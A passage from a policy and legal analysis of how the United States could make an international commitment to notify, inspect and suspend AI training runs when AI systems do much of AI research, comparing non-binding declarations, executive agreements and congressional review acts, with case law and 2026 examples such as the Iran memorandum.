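The AI commitment addresses Burnham's main concern. He warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement, and the share of AI research done by AI systems is one way to measure how near that point is. To turn the aim of quick reporting into something like duty (a), the governments would have to settle who reports, to whom, after what event and within how many hours. They would also have to choose between "should", "intend to" and "shall".

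Independent checking is the aim the United States is most likely to resist, if it requires a new international body. National institutes could do the checking instead, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs both the United States and China. A non-binding text would make it easier for them to join, but as New Delhi showed, such a text may contain very little once everyone has signed.

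### What a non-binding text can do

The clearest advantage is speed. The Political Declaration went from an American proposal to 47 endorsing states in nine months, and no legislature had to approve it. Sometimes leaders need hardly any text, as when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States praised non-binding instruments for their "flexibility" and "minimal procedural or other requirements" in a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The executive branch may still have to report such a text to Congress.

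Governments can also use a political commitment to agree on definitions. The states that endorsed the Political Declaration acknowledged that people understand "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" in different ways, and gave working definitions for the text. For the AI commitment, governments have to decide whether to count hours, tasks, lines of code or results, and who does the counting, before anyone can tell whether AI systems do more than a stated share of a company's research.

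A working group can then continue the work after the leaders' meeting. In the Technology Prosperity Deal, the two governments intended to convene a group of ministers within six months of the start date and to review progress every year. For the AI commitment, a similar group could test ways of measuring the trigger on real companies that consent, and replace any methods that fail. Changing the text would need only the written consent of both governments.

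Breaking a political promise may also make other governments trust the next one less. Stan argues that governments cite even the agreed wording of a G20 statement when they act at home, and that such wording is harder to undo than a speech. How much these effects restrain a large country is uncertain, and the history of the Technology Prosperity Deal is not encouraging.

In December 2025, three months after the signing, the United States suspended the deal. British officials said it had been pushing for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that British rules on food and industrial goods frustrated American officials. Michael Kratsios, the White House science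 adviser, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before cooperation could resume, according to AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*.

The text gave Kratsios some support. It provided that the deal would become operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal the two countries had reached in May 2025. In effect, the drafters had made AI cooperation conditional on trade, without defining how much progress was enough or who would judge it. The AI commitment's numerical trigger would leave less room for this kind of argument.

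Britain could only ask to resume talks. They restarted in February 2026, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the revival as partial in October, with the two sides stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Technology companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, so both governments had something to lose. The United States evidently thought the pressure on Britain outweighed any harm to its reputation.

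### What it cannot do

A political commitment does not change domestic law. In the Technology Prosperity Deal, the two governments set targets for nuclear regulators, such as reviewing reactor designs within two years, but cooperation was to stay within existing national legislation. A regulator that needed more time to meet its legal duties would still have to take it.

A non-binding commitment also gives the government no new powers over companies, so duty (b) alone would not oblige an AI company to admit inspectors. At least one federal appeals court has held that the president may make non-binding commitments to foreign companies, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling covered commitments consistent with the president's existing domestic powers.

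A non-binding political commitment also cannot bind a president's successors. Under a notice clause like the one in the Technology Prosperity Deal, 180 days' warning would be hoped for but not required.

If the United States broke its promise, the other government would have no legal claim, so it could not demand compensation or ask an international court to find a breach. It could complain, stop sending its own notifications or withhold help on something else. That may be enough when each side values what the other provides, but it is a weak remedy if a company has already finished the training run that the governments had promised to stop.

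### Whether some promises are better left non-binding

There are reasonable arguments for making commitments non-binding. Governments may accept more exact terms when a mistake would not breach international law. For example, a government might agree to a 72-hour deadline as a political commitment but insist on "as soon as practicable" in a treaty. Officials can also revise an outdated compute limit by exchanging letters, without new approval from Congress. Companies can join political commitments directly, as they did in Paris, but cannot be parties to a treaty.

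Critics reply that non-binding texts are easy to sign because they demand little, and that they can take the place of stronger ones, since governments that can point to a declaration may feel less pressure to accept binding rules. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called the Political Declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" work towards a treaty.

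In that case the criticism is hard to prove. The UN talks worked by consensus, so a few states could block a treaty, and they had done so for years before the United States proposed its declaration. Without the declaration, there might have been no text at all. The criticism is stronger when a binding agreement is within reach, because a declaration then gives reluctant governments a way to avoid it.

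How well a political commitment suits an AI obligation depends on whether a government would still want to keep the promise when the time came. Shared definitions and trial measurements suit one well, since both sides benefit from them and neither gains much by cheating. Notification is a less certain fit, because a government may not want a rival to learn that one of its companies is far ahead. Suspension fits worst, because the duty would apply just when a government most wanted to escape it, and the only penalty for refusing would be damage to its reputation.

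## Concluding an executive agreement on existing authority

If the president already has the legal authority, officials can sign a binding agreement that takes effect at once, sometimes before Congress or the public knows that it exists. Parts of the AI commitment could become obligations under international law this way, without the support of 67 senators or even a majority in each house.

The law professors Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, explain that every action of the federal government needs a basis in the Constitution or in an earlier federal enactment. For an executive agreement, officials often cite a combination of the president's own constitutional powers, existing statutes and earlier treaties.

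### The president's own powers

Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, does not mention executive agreements. But presidents have made them since the 1790s, and courts give weight to a long practice that Congress has accepted. A president can use the commander-in-chief power to agree on a ceasefire, a prisoner exchange or joint military exercises, and the power to recognise foreign governments to make agreements that accompany recognition. Presidents have also long used diplomacy to settle financial claims against other countries.

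The Supreme Court has addressed sole executive agreements in only four cases, all involving claims of this kind. The first two, United States v. Belmont (1937) and United States v. Pink (1942), arose from President Franklin Roosevelt's recognition of the Soviet Union in 1933. As part of that arrangement, the Soviet government transferred to the United States its claims to property in America that had belonged to nationalised Russian companies. The federal government then sued for one company's deposits with a New York banker and for the assets of a Russian insurer. The Court held that Roosevelt could make the agreement without the Senate, and that New York's law and policy could not block it. But the justices treated the settlement as part of recognising a foreign government, so the two cases give little support to agreements unconnected to the president's own powers.

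Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981) dealt with the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis. To carry it out, the president suspended American companies' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and sent the claims to an international tribunal. The Court found that neither of the two statutes the government cited specifically authorised the suspension, but upheld it because presidents had long settled such claims and Congress had implicitly approved the practice, notably in a 1949 law on claims settlements. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow, covering a settlement that was necessary to resolve a major foreign policy dispute in a field where Congress had acquiesced.

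In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that a California law had to give way to an executive agreement. The law required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era, while President Clinton's agreement with Germany covered compensation claims against private companies for wrongs in that period, including unpaid insurance policies. Mayer Brown's *Sole Executive Agreements and Their Role in US Law* (2023), a law firm's briefing, quotes the Court's view that "valid executive agreements are fit to preempt state law, just as treaties are". For the AI commitment, this ruling could help the president override a state law that conflicted with the agreement, but it would not by itself impose a new duty on an AI company.

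The Court declined to extend these cases in Medellín v. Texas (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexican prisoners, and his lawyers relied partly on the claims cases. The Court called the president's power to settle claims "narrow and strictly limited" and suggested that acquiescence by Congress counts only where the practice is particularly long-standing. Presidents have no comparable history of making binding agreements about AI research.

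### Justice Jackson's test

When a president's authority is uncertain, courts often turn to Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from interrupting production. The Court ruled against him. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power varies with the position that Congress has taken:

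- If Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president must rely on the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".
- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action stands only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

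An agreement to recognise a foreign government could survive even in the last category, because only the president can recognise governments. Mulligan is unsure whether courts would uphold a sole executive agreement that Congress opposed if the president's power in that field was ambiguous. Congress's silence helps a president more than its opposition, as it did in Dames & Moore.

A promise to warn another government about AI research probably starts in the zone of twilight, since Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. A promise to suspend training runs is closer to Youngstown, where the Supreme Court held that Truman could not seize private steel mills, even though he argued that the country's security depended on steel.

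### Existing statutes and earlier treaties

A statute gives an agreement a firmer basis. In Field v. Clark (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president make trade agreements, rejecting the objection that Congress had given away its legislative power and the Senate's share of the treaty power. Congress went further in March 1941, when the Lend-Lease Act allowed the president to supply any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States, on whatever terms he found satisfactory. Justia calls this the most extensive authority to make executive agreements that Congress has delegated. Under the resulting agreements, the United States supplied its allies with $40 billion of munitions and other goods.

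A statute can authorize agreements that Congress did not foresee. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 authorizes agreements on many subjects, and officials have cited it for agreements as different as sharing radar data and strengthening health care in South Africa. Congress once kept more control over such grants of authority by letting one or both houses veto an agreement. After the Supreme Court struck down these vetoes in 1983, Congress removed many of them but left the president's authority in place.

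An earlier treaty can also supply the authority. In Wilson v. Girard (1957), the Court upheld an agreement with Japan, made under the two countries' security treaty, on criminal jurisdiction over American troops. The treaty provided for later agreements on the subject, and when the Senate consented to the treaty, it knew this one was planned. It is uncertain whether the Court would have ruled the same way if the Senate had not known. Because AI research has no such treaty, the AI commitment would have to rely on statutes, the president's own powers or both.

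### What officials cite, and how well it fits

Since October 2023, the State Department has had to publish the legal basis for most new agreements. Statutes remain the most common basis. The Congressional Research Service found that, through October 2025, the department cited earlier treaties least often, and usually alongside another source. For example, it cited both a UN convention on drug trafficking and Article II of the Constitution for agreements with Ecuador, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire on illegal activity at sea.

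The department relied on Article II alone for some important agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine and the multilateral agreement that set up the Board of Peace, a body President Trump first proposed for Gaza. For the Ukraine agreement, it cited the president's roles as commander in chief and in conducting foreign relations. For the Board of Peace, it cited only the "conduct of foreign relations", a power that Article II does not expressly mention, and gave no further explanation. A president who thinks this is enough to establish an international body would probably think it is enough to promise to share warnings about AI. But these citations show only what the executive branch believes, and a court might not agree.

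Hathaway and colleagues examined how well the cited authority supported earlier agreements. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, they obtained 5,689 memos that the department had sent to Congress with unclassified agreements between January 1989 and January 2017. Over nearly two years, a team read the roughly 1,000 different authorities cited in the memos. They scored each authority on a five-point scale, from express power to conclude an agreement down to no arguable power, and gave each memo the score of its strongest authority. They put memos that cited only the Constitution, or nothing at all, into separate groups.

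| Strongest authority in the memo | All agreements | Science, space and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Express power to conclude agreements | 2,521 (44%) | 73 (13%) |
| Power to negotiate agreements | 411 (7%) | 163 (30%) |
| Power to give aid or make economic arrangements | 695 (12%) | 18 (3%) |
| Power to cooperate with foreign countries | 693 (12%) | 185 (34%) |
| No arguable power | 983 (17%) | 93 (17%) |
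| Constitution only | 374 (7%) | 17 (3%) |
| Nothing cited | 12 (0.2%) | 2 (0.4%) |

Fewer than half of the memos cited a law that expressly allowed the president to conclude an agreement, and even that figure may be too high. The researchers counted a law if it authorised any international agreement, even if it didn't authorise the one in the memo. When they checked a random sample of 93 agreements with the top score, the law behind the score covered the particular agreement in 76 percent of cases and gave no support at all in only three cases.

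The memos may also understate the government's legal case, because their writers are usually not lawyers and may not have cited the best authority available. Three-quarters of the memos in the "no arguable power" group also cited Article II, so some of those agreements may have been valid as sole executive agreements. The researchers did not conclude that any particular share of the agreements was unlawful.

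The science and technology figures are the most relevant to AI. Only 13 percent of the memos for these agreements cited express authority, compared with 83 percent for humanitarian agreements. Officials have evidently been willing to make science agreements under laws that direct them to negotiate or cooperate but do not mention concluding agreements.

### The dispute over statutes that do not mention agreements

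Some lawyers think a president needs even less than that. In 2016, Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro argued that presidents can make agreements that complement existing federal law, even if no statute authorises them and they fall outside the president's independent powers. They called these "Executive Agreements+". Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer under President Obama, had used similar reasoning to defend the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a multilateral text on intellectual property. He said existing law let the government do everything the agreement required, and that Congress had called for work with other countries on the subject.

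Supporters of this view argue that such an agreement takes little from Congress. The president promises only to use powers that Congress has already granted, and no company or citizen faces a new legal duty. Many regulatory problems also cross borders, and an agency may struggle to carry out a law on them without foreign help. If Congress dislikes the result, it can change the law or forbid the agreement.

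The main objection is that permission to do something does not include permission to promise another country that the United States will keep doing it. Once the president has made that promise, Congress could put the country in breach by changing the domestic law. Hathaway and colleagues, who had criticised the theory before their study, add that an agreement can be consistent with the law without being authorised by it. They also checked the agreements that Bodansky and Spiro had given as examples. Wherever a memo existed, the government had cited at least one statute or treaty that plausibly authorised the agreement. Congress can hardly have accepted the theory from these memos, since the government never presented it there.

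The objection seems convincing when a law covers only conduct inside the United States and the president's lawyers argue that an agreement happens to be consistent with it. It is weaker when Congress has told officials to work with foreign governments on the subject, because agreements are a normal way to do that.

Trade policy has drawn wider attention to the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* reports that the last general law authorising major trade agreements expired in 2021, and that scholars have since noticed more "mini-deals" that Congress has not specifically approved. For example, when the Biden administration made a critical minerals agreement with Japan in March 2023, members of both parties complained that the US Trade Representative had exceeded her authority. *Foreign Commerce Power*, a California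 Law Review article, describes the executive branch's usual defence as a "hybridized theory", which combines an implied presidential power over foreign affairs with statutes that often do not mention agreements.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Act allows a president who has declared an emergency to "regulate" imports, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Court held by six votes to three that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that Congress has always used explicit words when delegating that power.

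Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic and political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. They refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, at least on tariffs. The other three thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The Court therefore has no majority on whether the doctrine covers statutes about foreign relations.

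The ruling concerned a power to tax imports, not a power to make promises to other governments, so it does not directly narrow the practice of making agreements under loosely worded statutes. IELP Blog's *What happens to all the frameworks, deals, and agreements negotiated by USTR* (2026) explains that executive branch officials had also separated their authority to negotiate trade deals from their authority to impose the tariffs, apparently expecting that the deals could outlast the tariffs.

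The indirect effect could be larger. The official summary of the decision describes Dames & Moore as "exceedingly narrow", which makes it a less promising precedent for new uses. Del Terzo (2026) argues in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that the ruling may affect delegated powers well beyond trade, although the doctrine's future is unsettled. A president can probably still conclude a modest agreement under a general statute on cooperation. A promise that depends on finding a large new power over private business in an old law now looks riskier.

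### Statutes that could support an AI agreement

The most obvious candidate for existing authority is a pair of provisions on science and technology. One gives the secretary of state primary responsibility for coordinating and overseeing major science and technology agreements with other countries. The other states that US policy is to support such agreements when they are mutually beneficial. Officials cited the first provision 239 times in the memos that Hathaway and colleagues studied. The researchers read the two provisions together as giving authority to negotiate agreements, but not clearly to conclude them. The government can reply that Congress would hardly have assigned someone to oversee these agreements unless it expected the executive branch to make them.

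These provisions would best support a technical agreement, such as one on joint research into measuring the share of AI research that AI systems perform. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 could add some support, because it directs the executive branch to encourage cooperation on assessing trustworthy AI. But the Act refers to cooperation with strategic allies, so it would help with an agreement with Britain more than one with China. It does not mention binding agreements either.

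The US Trade Representative's general authority over trade negotiations might support an agreement on standards. The State Department has cited that authority for an agreement with Saudi Arabia on motor vehicle safety standards. By analogy, two governments could agree to accept each other's safety tests for AI products that companies sell across borders. The authority is a poor fit for the AI commitment, which concerns research inside a company and would apply even if the company never exported the resulting model.

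Export controls give the government power over companies, but mostly when technology leaves the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 favours controls that several countries apply together, so a president could cite it as authority for a promise to withhold advanced chips from foreign companies that exceeded an agreed compute limit. The Act would not obviously let the president stop an American company from using chips it already owned in an American data centre.

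The emergency powers act lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions as well as regulate them, which may make it more useful for suspension, and the tariff ruling left those powers in place. But the act covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat must come mainly from outside the United States. A training run that an American company conducts domestically on its own computers does not easily meet either condition.

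None of these laws grants authority comparable to that in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which expressly authorises executive agreements on data-sharing with certain foreign governments. That Act covers access to electronic data in criminal investigations, not reports about AI research, but it shows that Congress knows how to grant this kind of authority when it wants to.

### What a president could promise today

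The president can probably agree to notification on existing authority. Presidents communicate with foreign governments as part of their ordinary constitutional role, and earlier presidents used executive agreements to arrange warnings of missile launches. The science provisions add some congressional support, which moves the promise closer to Jackson's strongest category. The counterarguments are that these provisions concern scientific cooperation, whereas duty (a) is a security warning, and that the president's power to communicate with other governments does not necessarily include the power to bind the country to do so.

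Confidentiality is a more practical problem. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authorisation. A notice that named a company and gave the exact share of its research that AI systems perform could conflict with that law, and a conflict would put the president in Jackson's weakest category. Negotiators could reduce the risk by promising to report only that an unnamed company had crossed the threshold, and by limiting the duty to information that the government already holds and may lawfully share.

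Existing authority probably covers only inspections that a company agrees to. The president could promise to admit inspectors to the country and send American experts with them.

The president probably could not suspend private AI training through an executive agreement based on existing authority. The best argument for such a power comes from Dames & Moore, in which an executive agreement that no statute fully authorised stopped private companies from pursuing their lawsuits in American courts. A president could argue that a temporary halt to a dangerous training run is no greater a burden, and that the danger to national security is at least as serious as the Iran hostage crisis. But the companies in Dames & Moore could still take their claims to a tribunal, and the president was using a power that Congress had accepted for generations. Neither is true of an order to stop research. Youngstown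 is the closer precedent, and a court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably be even less receptive to the president's argument.

The duty to suspend training is also more likely to reach a court than the duty to notify. A promise to notify might never face a legal challenge unless a company objected to a disclosure about itself. A company that had to halt an expensive training run could sue immediately, as the steel companies did in 1952. If the company won, the United States would still owe the other government the promised suspension.

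To avoid that result, the president could promise only to ask Congress for the power to suspend training when AI systems crossed the agreed share. Existing authority would probably support this promise, but Congress could refuse, or the training run might finish before Congress voted.

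## Using a majority vote of both houses

Congress can use ordinary legislation to supply the powers the president lacks for the AI commitment, most importantly the power to make a company stop a training run. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), a guide to how Congress can influence international promises, describes several ways to do this.

Congress can authorise agreements in advance or vote on a finished text. An advance authorisation may leave the terms largely to the president or set detailed conditions. The CLOUD Act, for example, limits data-sharing agreements to countries with strong protections for privacy and civil liberties. Some laws combine the two approaches, allowing the president to negotiate and sign an agreement but requiring Congress to approve it before it enters into force.

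Under a "report and wait" law, the executive branch must send Congress the text and then wait for a set period. Some of these laws let the text take effect when the period ends unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. Others require Congress to pass a law approving it. Report and wait is common for trade agreements, but Congress has also applied it to non-binding texts.

### How many votes each design needs

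A joint resolution has the force of law. It must pass both houses and then go to the president, exactly like a bill.

Approval needs a simple majority in each house, since a president who wants the agreement will sign the resolution. In practice, approval is harder to win in the Senate, because senators can usually prolong a debate until 60 of them vote to end it. Congress can avoid this by passing a statute that sets faster procedures. These typically limit debate, forbid amendments and guarantee a vote by a certain date.

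Disapproval is much harder because the president who negotiated the agreement will normally veto a resolution against it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

| Vote | House, if all 435 members vote | Senate, if all 100 senators vote | Result if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by ordinary legislation | 218 | 51, but usually 60 to end debate first | No agreement |
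| Approval under fast procedures | 218 | 51 | No agreement |
| Disapproval over a veto | 290 | 67 | The agreement takes effect |
| Consent to a treaty | No vote | 67 | No treaty |

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can defeat one. Under a disapproval law, 34 senators can also save an agreement by upholding the president's veto, even if the other 66 and the whole House oppose it. This imbalance dates from 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled against congressional vetoes.

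### The 1972 vote on nuclear arms

The Interim Agreement of 1972, which came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), is the main example of Congress approving an arms agreement by majority vote. President Nixon signed it in Moscow on 26 May. Congress passed a joint resolution approving it in September, and it entered into force on 3 October, the same day as the companion treaty on missile defence. The majority route needed fewer votes than the treaty route but was no faster in this case.

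Congress also used the resolution to influence the next negotiation. Senator Henry Jackson secured a provision urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The provision did not change the agreement Nixon had signed, but the Senate used it to warn later negotiators what it expected.

A vote on a finished text suits duty (c) of the AI commitment, because members could see the exact compute limit and trigger before agreeing to them. But the 1972 resolution had less to do, because it covered missile forces that the government owned. A resolution on the AI commitment would also have to include powers over private companies, and each power would give members another reason to vote no.

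### Nuclear cooperation agreements

Report and wait has long been used in civil nuclear trade. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with a foreign country before American companies can supply it with reactors and certain nuclear materials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, the president must determine in writing that the agreement will promote "the common defense and security" and will not put it at unreasonable risk. Congress then reviews the text for two periods totaling 90 days of continuous session. A recess can make the wait considerably longer than 90 calendar days.

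According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, an agreement needs a vote of approval only if its contents fail to meet certain criteria, though Congress can still vote to disapprove an agreement that meets them. A president who accepts Congress's conditions therefore has a much easier path, and negotiators can tell the other government why a particular safeguard is worth accepting.

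Trump used the procedure in 2026 for a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. He announced it on 22 July and sent it to Congress on 24 August, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agreement would last 30 years and give American companies a central role in the Saudi nuclear industry. Critics objected that international inspectors would have access only to sites that Saudi Arabia declared, and that the two governments would study whether to build a uranium enrichment plant in the country.

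Four House Democrats introduced a resolution disapproving the Saudi nuclear deal on 16 September. ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported that a vote could follow the November elections, but that the resolution would need two-thirds support to survive a Trump veto. Senator Edward Markey's *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* (Markey 2026) would reverse the default by letting the agreement take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. Trump could veto that bill too, so Markey would need the same two-thirds to make the agreement depend on a majority vote.

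Congress evidently has the most influence under section 123 when it writes the criteria, long before any particular agreement reaches it. It also controls access to American technology, which foreign governments want. An AI law could copy this by forbidding exports of advanced chips to any country without an agreement on inspections. That would give a foreign government a reason to accept duty (b), but it would not open American companies to foreign inspectors.

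### The Iran review act

Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015, while President Obama was negotiating the nuclear deal that his successor later abandoned. Only one senator voted against the act. Unlike Section 123, which covers binding agreements on nuclear trade, the review act includes political commitments, because it covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme under which the United States commits to act, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". Side agreements, technical understandings and implementing documents count as part of the agreement.

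Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) sets out the procedure. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress:

- the text and all related materials;
- the secretary of state's assessment of whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance;
- a certification that the terms are appropriate in light of American goals on the spread of nuclear weapons.

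Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, during which the president may not waive or reduce statutory sanctions on Iran. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, the president cannot waive or reduce them at all. If Congress approves the agreement or does nothing, the president can use any waiver powers already in the sanctions laws.

The Congressional Research Service finds no special procedures for these resolutions, although some commentators describe a fast track. The Senate's usual rules therefore apply, and ending debate takes 60 votes. In September 2015, only 58 senators voted to end debate on disapproving Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, so he never had to use his veto.

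Disapproval under the review act takes away the president's legal means of performing the American side of the agreement, but does not cancel the agreement itself. Congress could design the act this way because it had created the sanctions, and the president could lift them only with powers that Congress had granted. Inaction by Congress also has less legal effect than it does under section 123. A nuclear trade agreement that Congress does not block within 90 days takes effect under a law that provides for such agreements, whereas 30 days of inaction on an Iran deal only restores the powers that the act had suspended, and the deal remains a political commitment.

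### The dispute over the Islamabad Memorandum

The review act was tested for a second time in 2026. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. On 17 June, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a three-page memorandum to end the fighting and allow up to 60 days, extendable by consent, to negotiate a final deal.

In the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (Iran Watch, 2026), Iran reaffirmed that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons" and agreed to leave its nuclear programme as it was until the final deal. The two governments agreed to settle later what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution under international supervision as the minimum. The United States promised that the Treasury would issue waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately upon the signing". If the review act applied, it required Trump to delay those waivers.

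Senators of both parties called for a review on 15 June, before the signing, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). The next day Trump said he was willing to send the deal to Congress, as The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026) reported. On 17 June the senior Democrats on three House committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio when the administration would comply with the act, in a letter published by House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026).

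The White House sent Congress the memorandum on 18 June. Under the act, the supporting documents were due by 22 June and sanctions relief had to wait until about 18 July. On 22 June the Treasury issued a licence that let Iran produce, ship and sell oil for 60 days.

#### The administration's position

Vice President JD Vance said officials were "quite confident" that they could lift the sanctions temporarily without going to Congress. Semafor reported that he was relying on a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the president on the law. The administration did not publish the memo, so its reasoning is unknown.

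Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once led that office, set out the arguments he expected from it in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*. Government lawyers might claim that:

- the memorandum only postponed the nuclear questions, so it was not yet an agreement about Iran's nuclear programme;
- Congress meant the act to cover Obama's deal and nothing later;
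- the ban on relief begins only when a president formally submits an agreement;
- the act interferes with the president's constitutional power to negotiate with foreign governments.

The Congressional Research Service gave the first argument some support. Writing before the text was public, it thought a president might not have to submit an "agreement to agree", such as an Iranian promise to negotiate enrichment limits later. But it added that Congress may well have wanted to review such a promise if sanctions relief came with it.

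#### The critics' position

Goldsmith rejected all four arguments. Iran had made an immediate promise to leave its nuclear programme unchanged, so the memorandum was more than a plan for talks. The act mentions the Obama-era negotiations, but its main duties apply to "the President" and to any agreement that fits the definition. The ban on relief covers the period allowed for submission as well as the review period, so a president cannot avoid it by submitting nothing. On the constitutional argument, Goldsmith knew of no Supreme Court ruling that lets a president use a statutory power while ignoring its conditions.

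Two former State Department lawyers, Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, reached the same conclusion even though they disagree about Iran policy. In *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), they wrote that there was no sign of the verification assessment or the president's certification in the submission. Vance had mentioned "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them oral, and the envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly mentioned a side letter on nuclear inspections, but Congress apparently received none of these.

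The memorandum's drafting could have caused another argument, because it was unclear whether the text was legally binding. Kittrie explains in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that the two presidents used words such as "undertake" and "agree", which suggest a binding text, but left out the usual clauses on entry into force, amendment and termination. This made no difference under the 2015 review act, which covers both binding and non-binding agreements.

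The critics have the better reading of the text, at least against the arguments Goldsmith anticipated. But some who agreed with them still didn't want the administration to wait. Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* accepts that the act barred the oil waivers for about 35 days, and argues that Congress should repeal it for that reason. In its view, the act made Trump choose between breaking the law and delaying a promise on which a ceasefire depended, and Congress should never have put a president in that position.

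#### What followed

Nobody enforced the act. Goldsmith had predicted this because Trump's party controlled Congress and a resolution of disapproval would have needed enough votes to override a veto. A lawsuit would also have struggled. To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the court can remedy, and few people, if any, could show that a waiver of sanctions on Iran injured them in that way. Even JINSA's *Congress Must Review Iran MOU* (2026), a paper from a pro-Israel think tank in Washington that called for a full debate, doubted that the act could be more than a "speedbump".

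The deal failed for other reasons. In early July, projectiles hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. On 7 July the United States struck targets in Iran and reimposed the oil sanctions, and the next day Trump said of the memorandum, "To me, I think it's over", according to Max Boot of the Council on Foreign Relations. Some days later, Alhurra reported that neither government had formally abandoned the memorandum.

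The Treasury had therefore granted the oil licence and withdrawn it before the 30-day review would have ended. Companies that had relied on the licence had about two weeks. Alpert (2026), in *Expert Q&A*, calls the episode a "cautionary tale" and expects companies to be wary of any similar licence. She attributes it mainly to the unresolved underlying conflict, which a vote in Congress would not have changed.

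The act got Congress the text within a day of the signing and gave both parties a specific law to cite when they asked for it. But the ban on sanctions relief depended on a president's willingness to obey it and on how the president's own lawyers interpreted the law.

### A review act for AI

Congress could not simply copy the Iran act for the AI commitment, because that act works by suspending powers the president already has. The president has no clear power to halt a private training run, so Congress would have to create that power and decide when the president could use it.

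This is an advantage for enforcement. If officials ordered a company to stop training before Congress had authorized them to do so, the company could show an obvious injury and go to court. In the Iran case, the disputed act benefited a foreign government, and hardly anyone could challenge it.

An AI review act could treat the three duties differently:

| Subject | Possible rule | Closest model |
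|---|---|---|
| Texts covered | Any understanding with a foreign government on notifying, inspecting or limiting AI training, binding or not, including interim texts and side letters | Iran review act |
| Documents | Full text within five days, with an assessment of whether each side can verify the other's compliance | Iran review act |
| Duty (a), notification | Takes effect on signature | Authority in advance |
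| Duty (b), inspection | Takes effect after 60 days unless Congress disapproves, if the text meets set criteria; otherwise needs approval | Section 123 |
| Duty (c), suspension | Takes effect only if Congress approves, with a guaranteed vote within 60 days | 1972 joint resolution, with fast procedures added |
| Powers over companies | Begin when the related duty takes effect | None |
| Expiry | The authority to make new agreements ends after five years unless Congress renews it | Sunset clauses in other laws |

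Notification can begin at once because the president can probably already agree to it. The act should still add an exception to the Trade Secrets Act, so that officials can name the company and give the details.

Congress could require that both countries admit inspectors on equal terms, that inspectors protect trade secrets, and that the agreement define how inspectors will measure the share of AI research done by AI systems. If the president negotiated an agreement that met all these conditions, the only remaining risk would be a disapproval vote.

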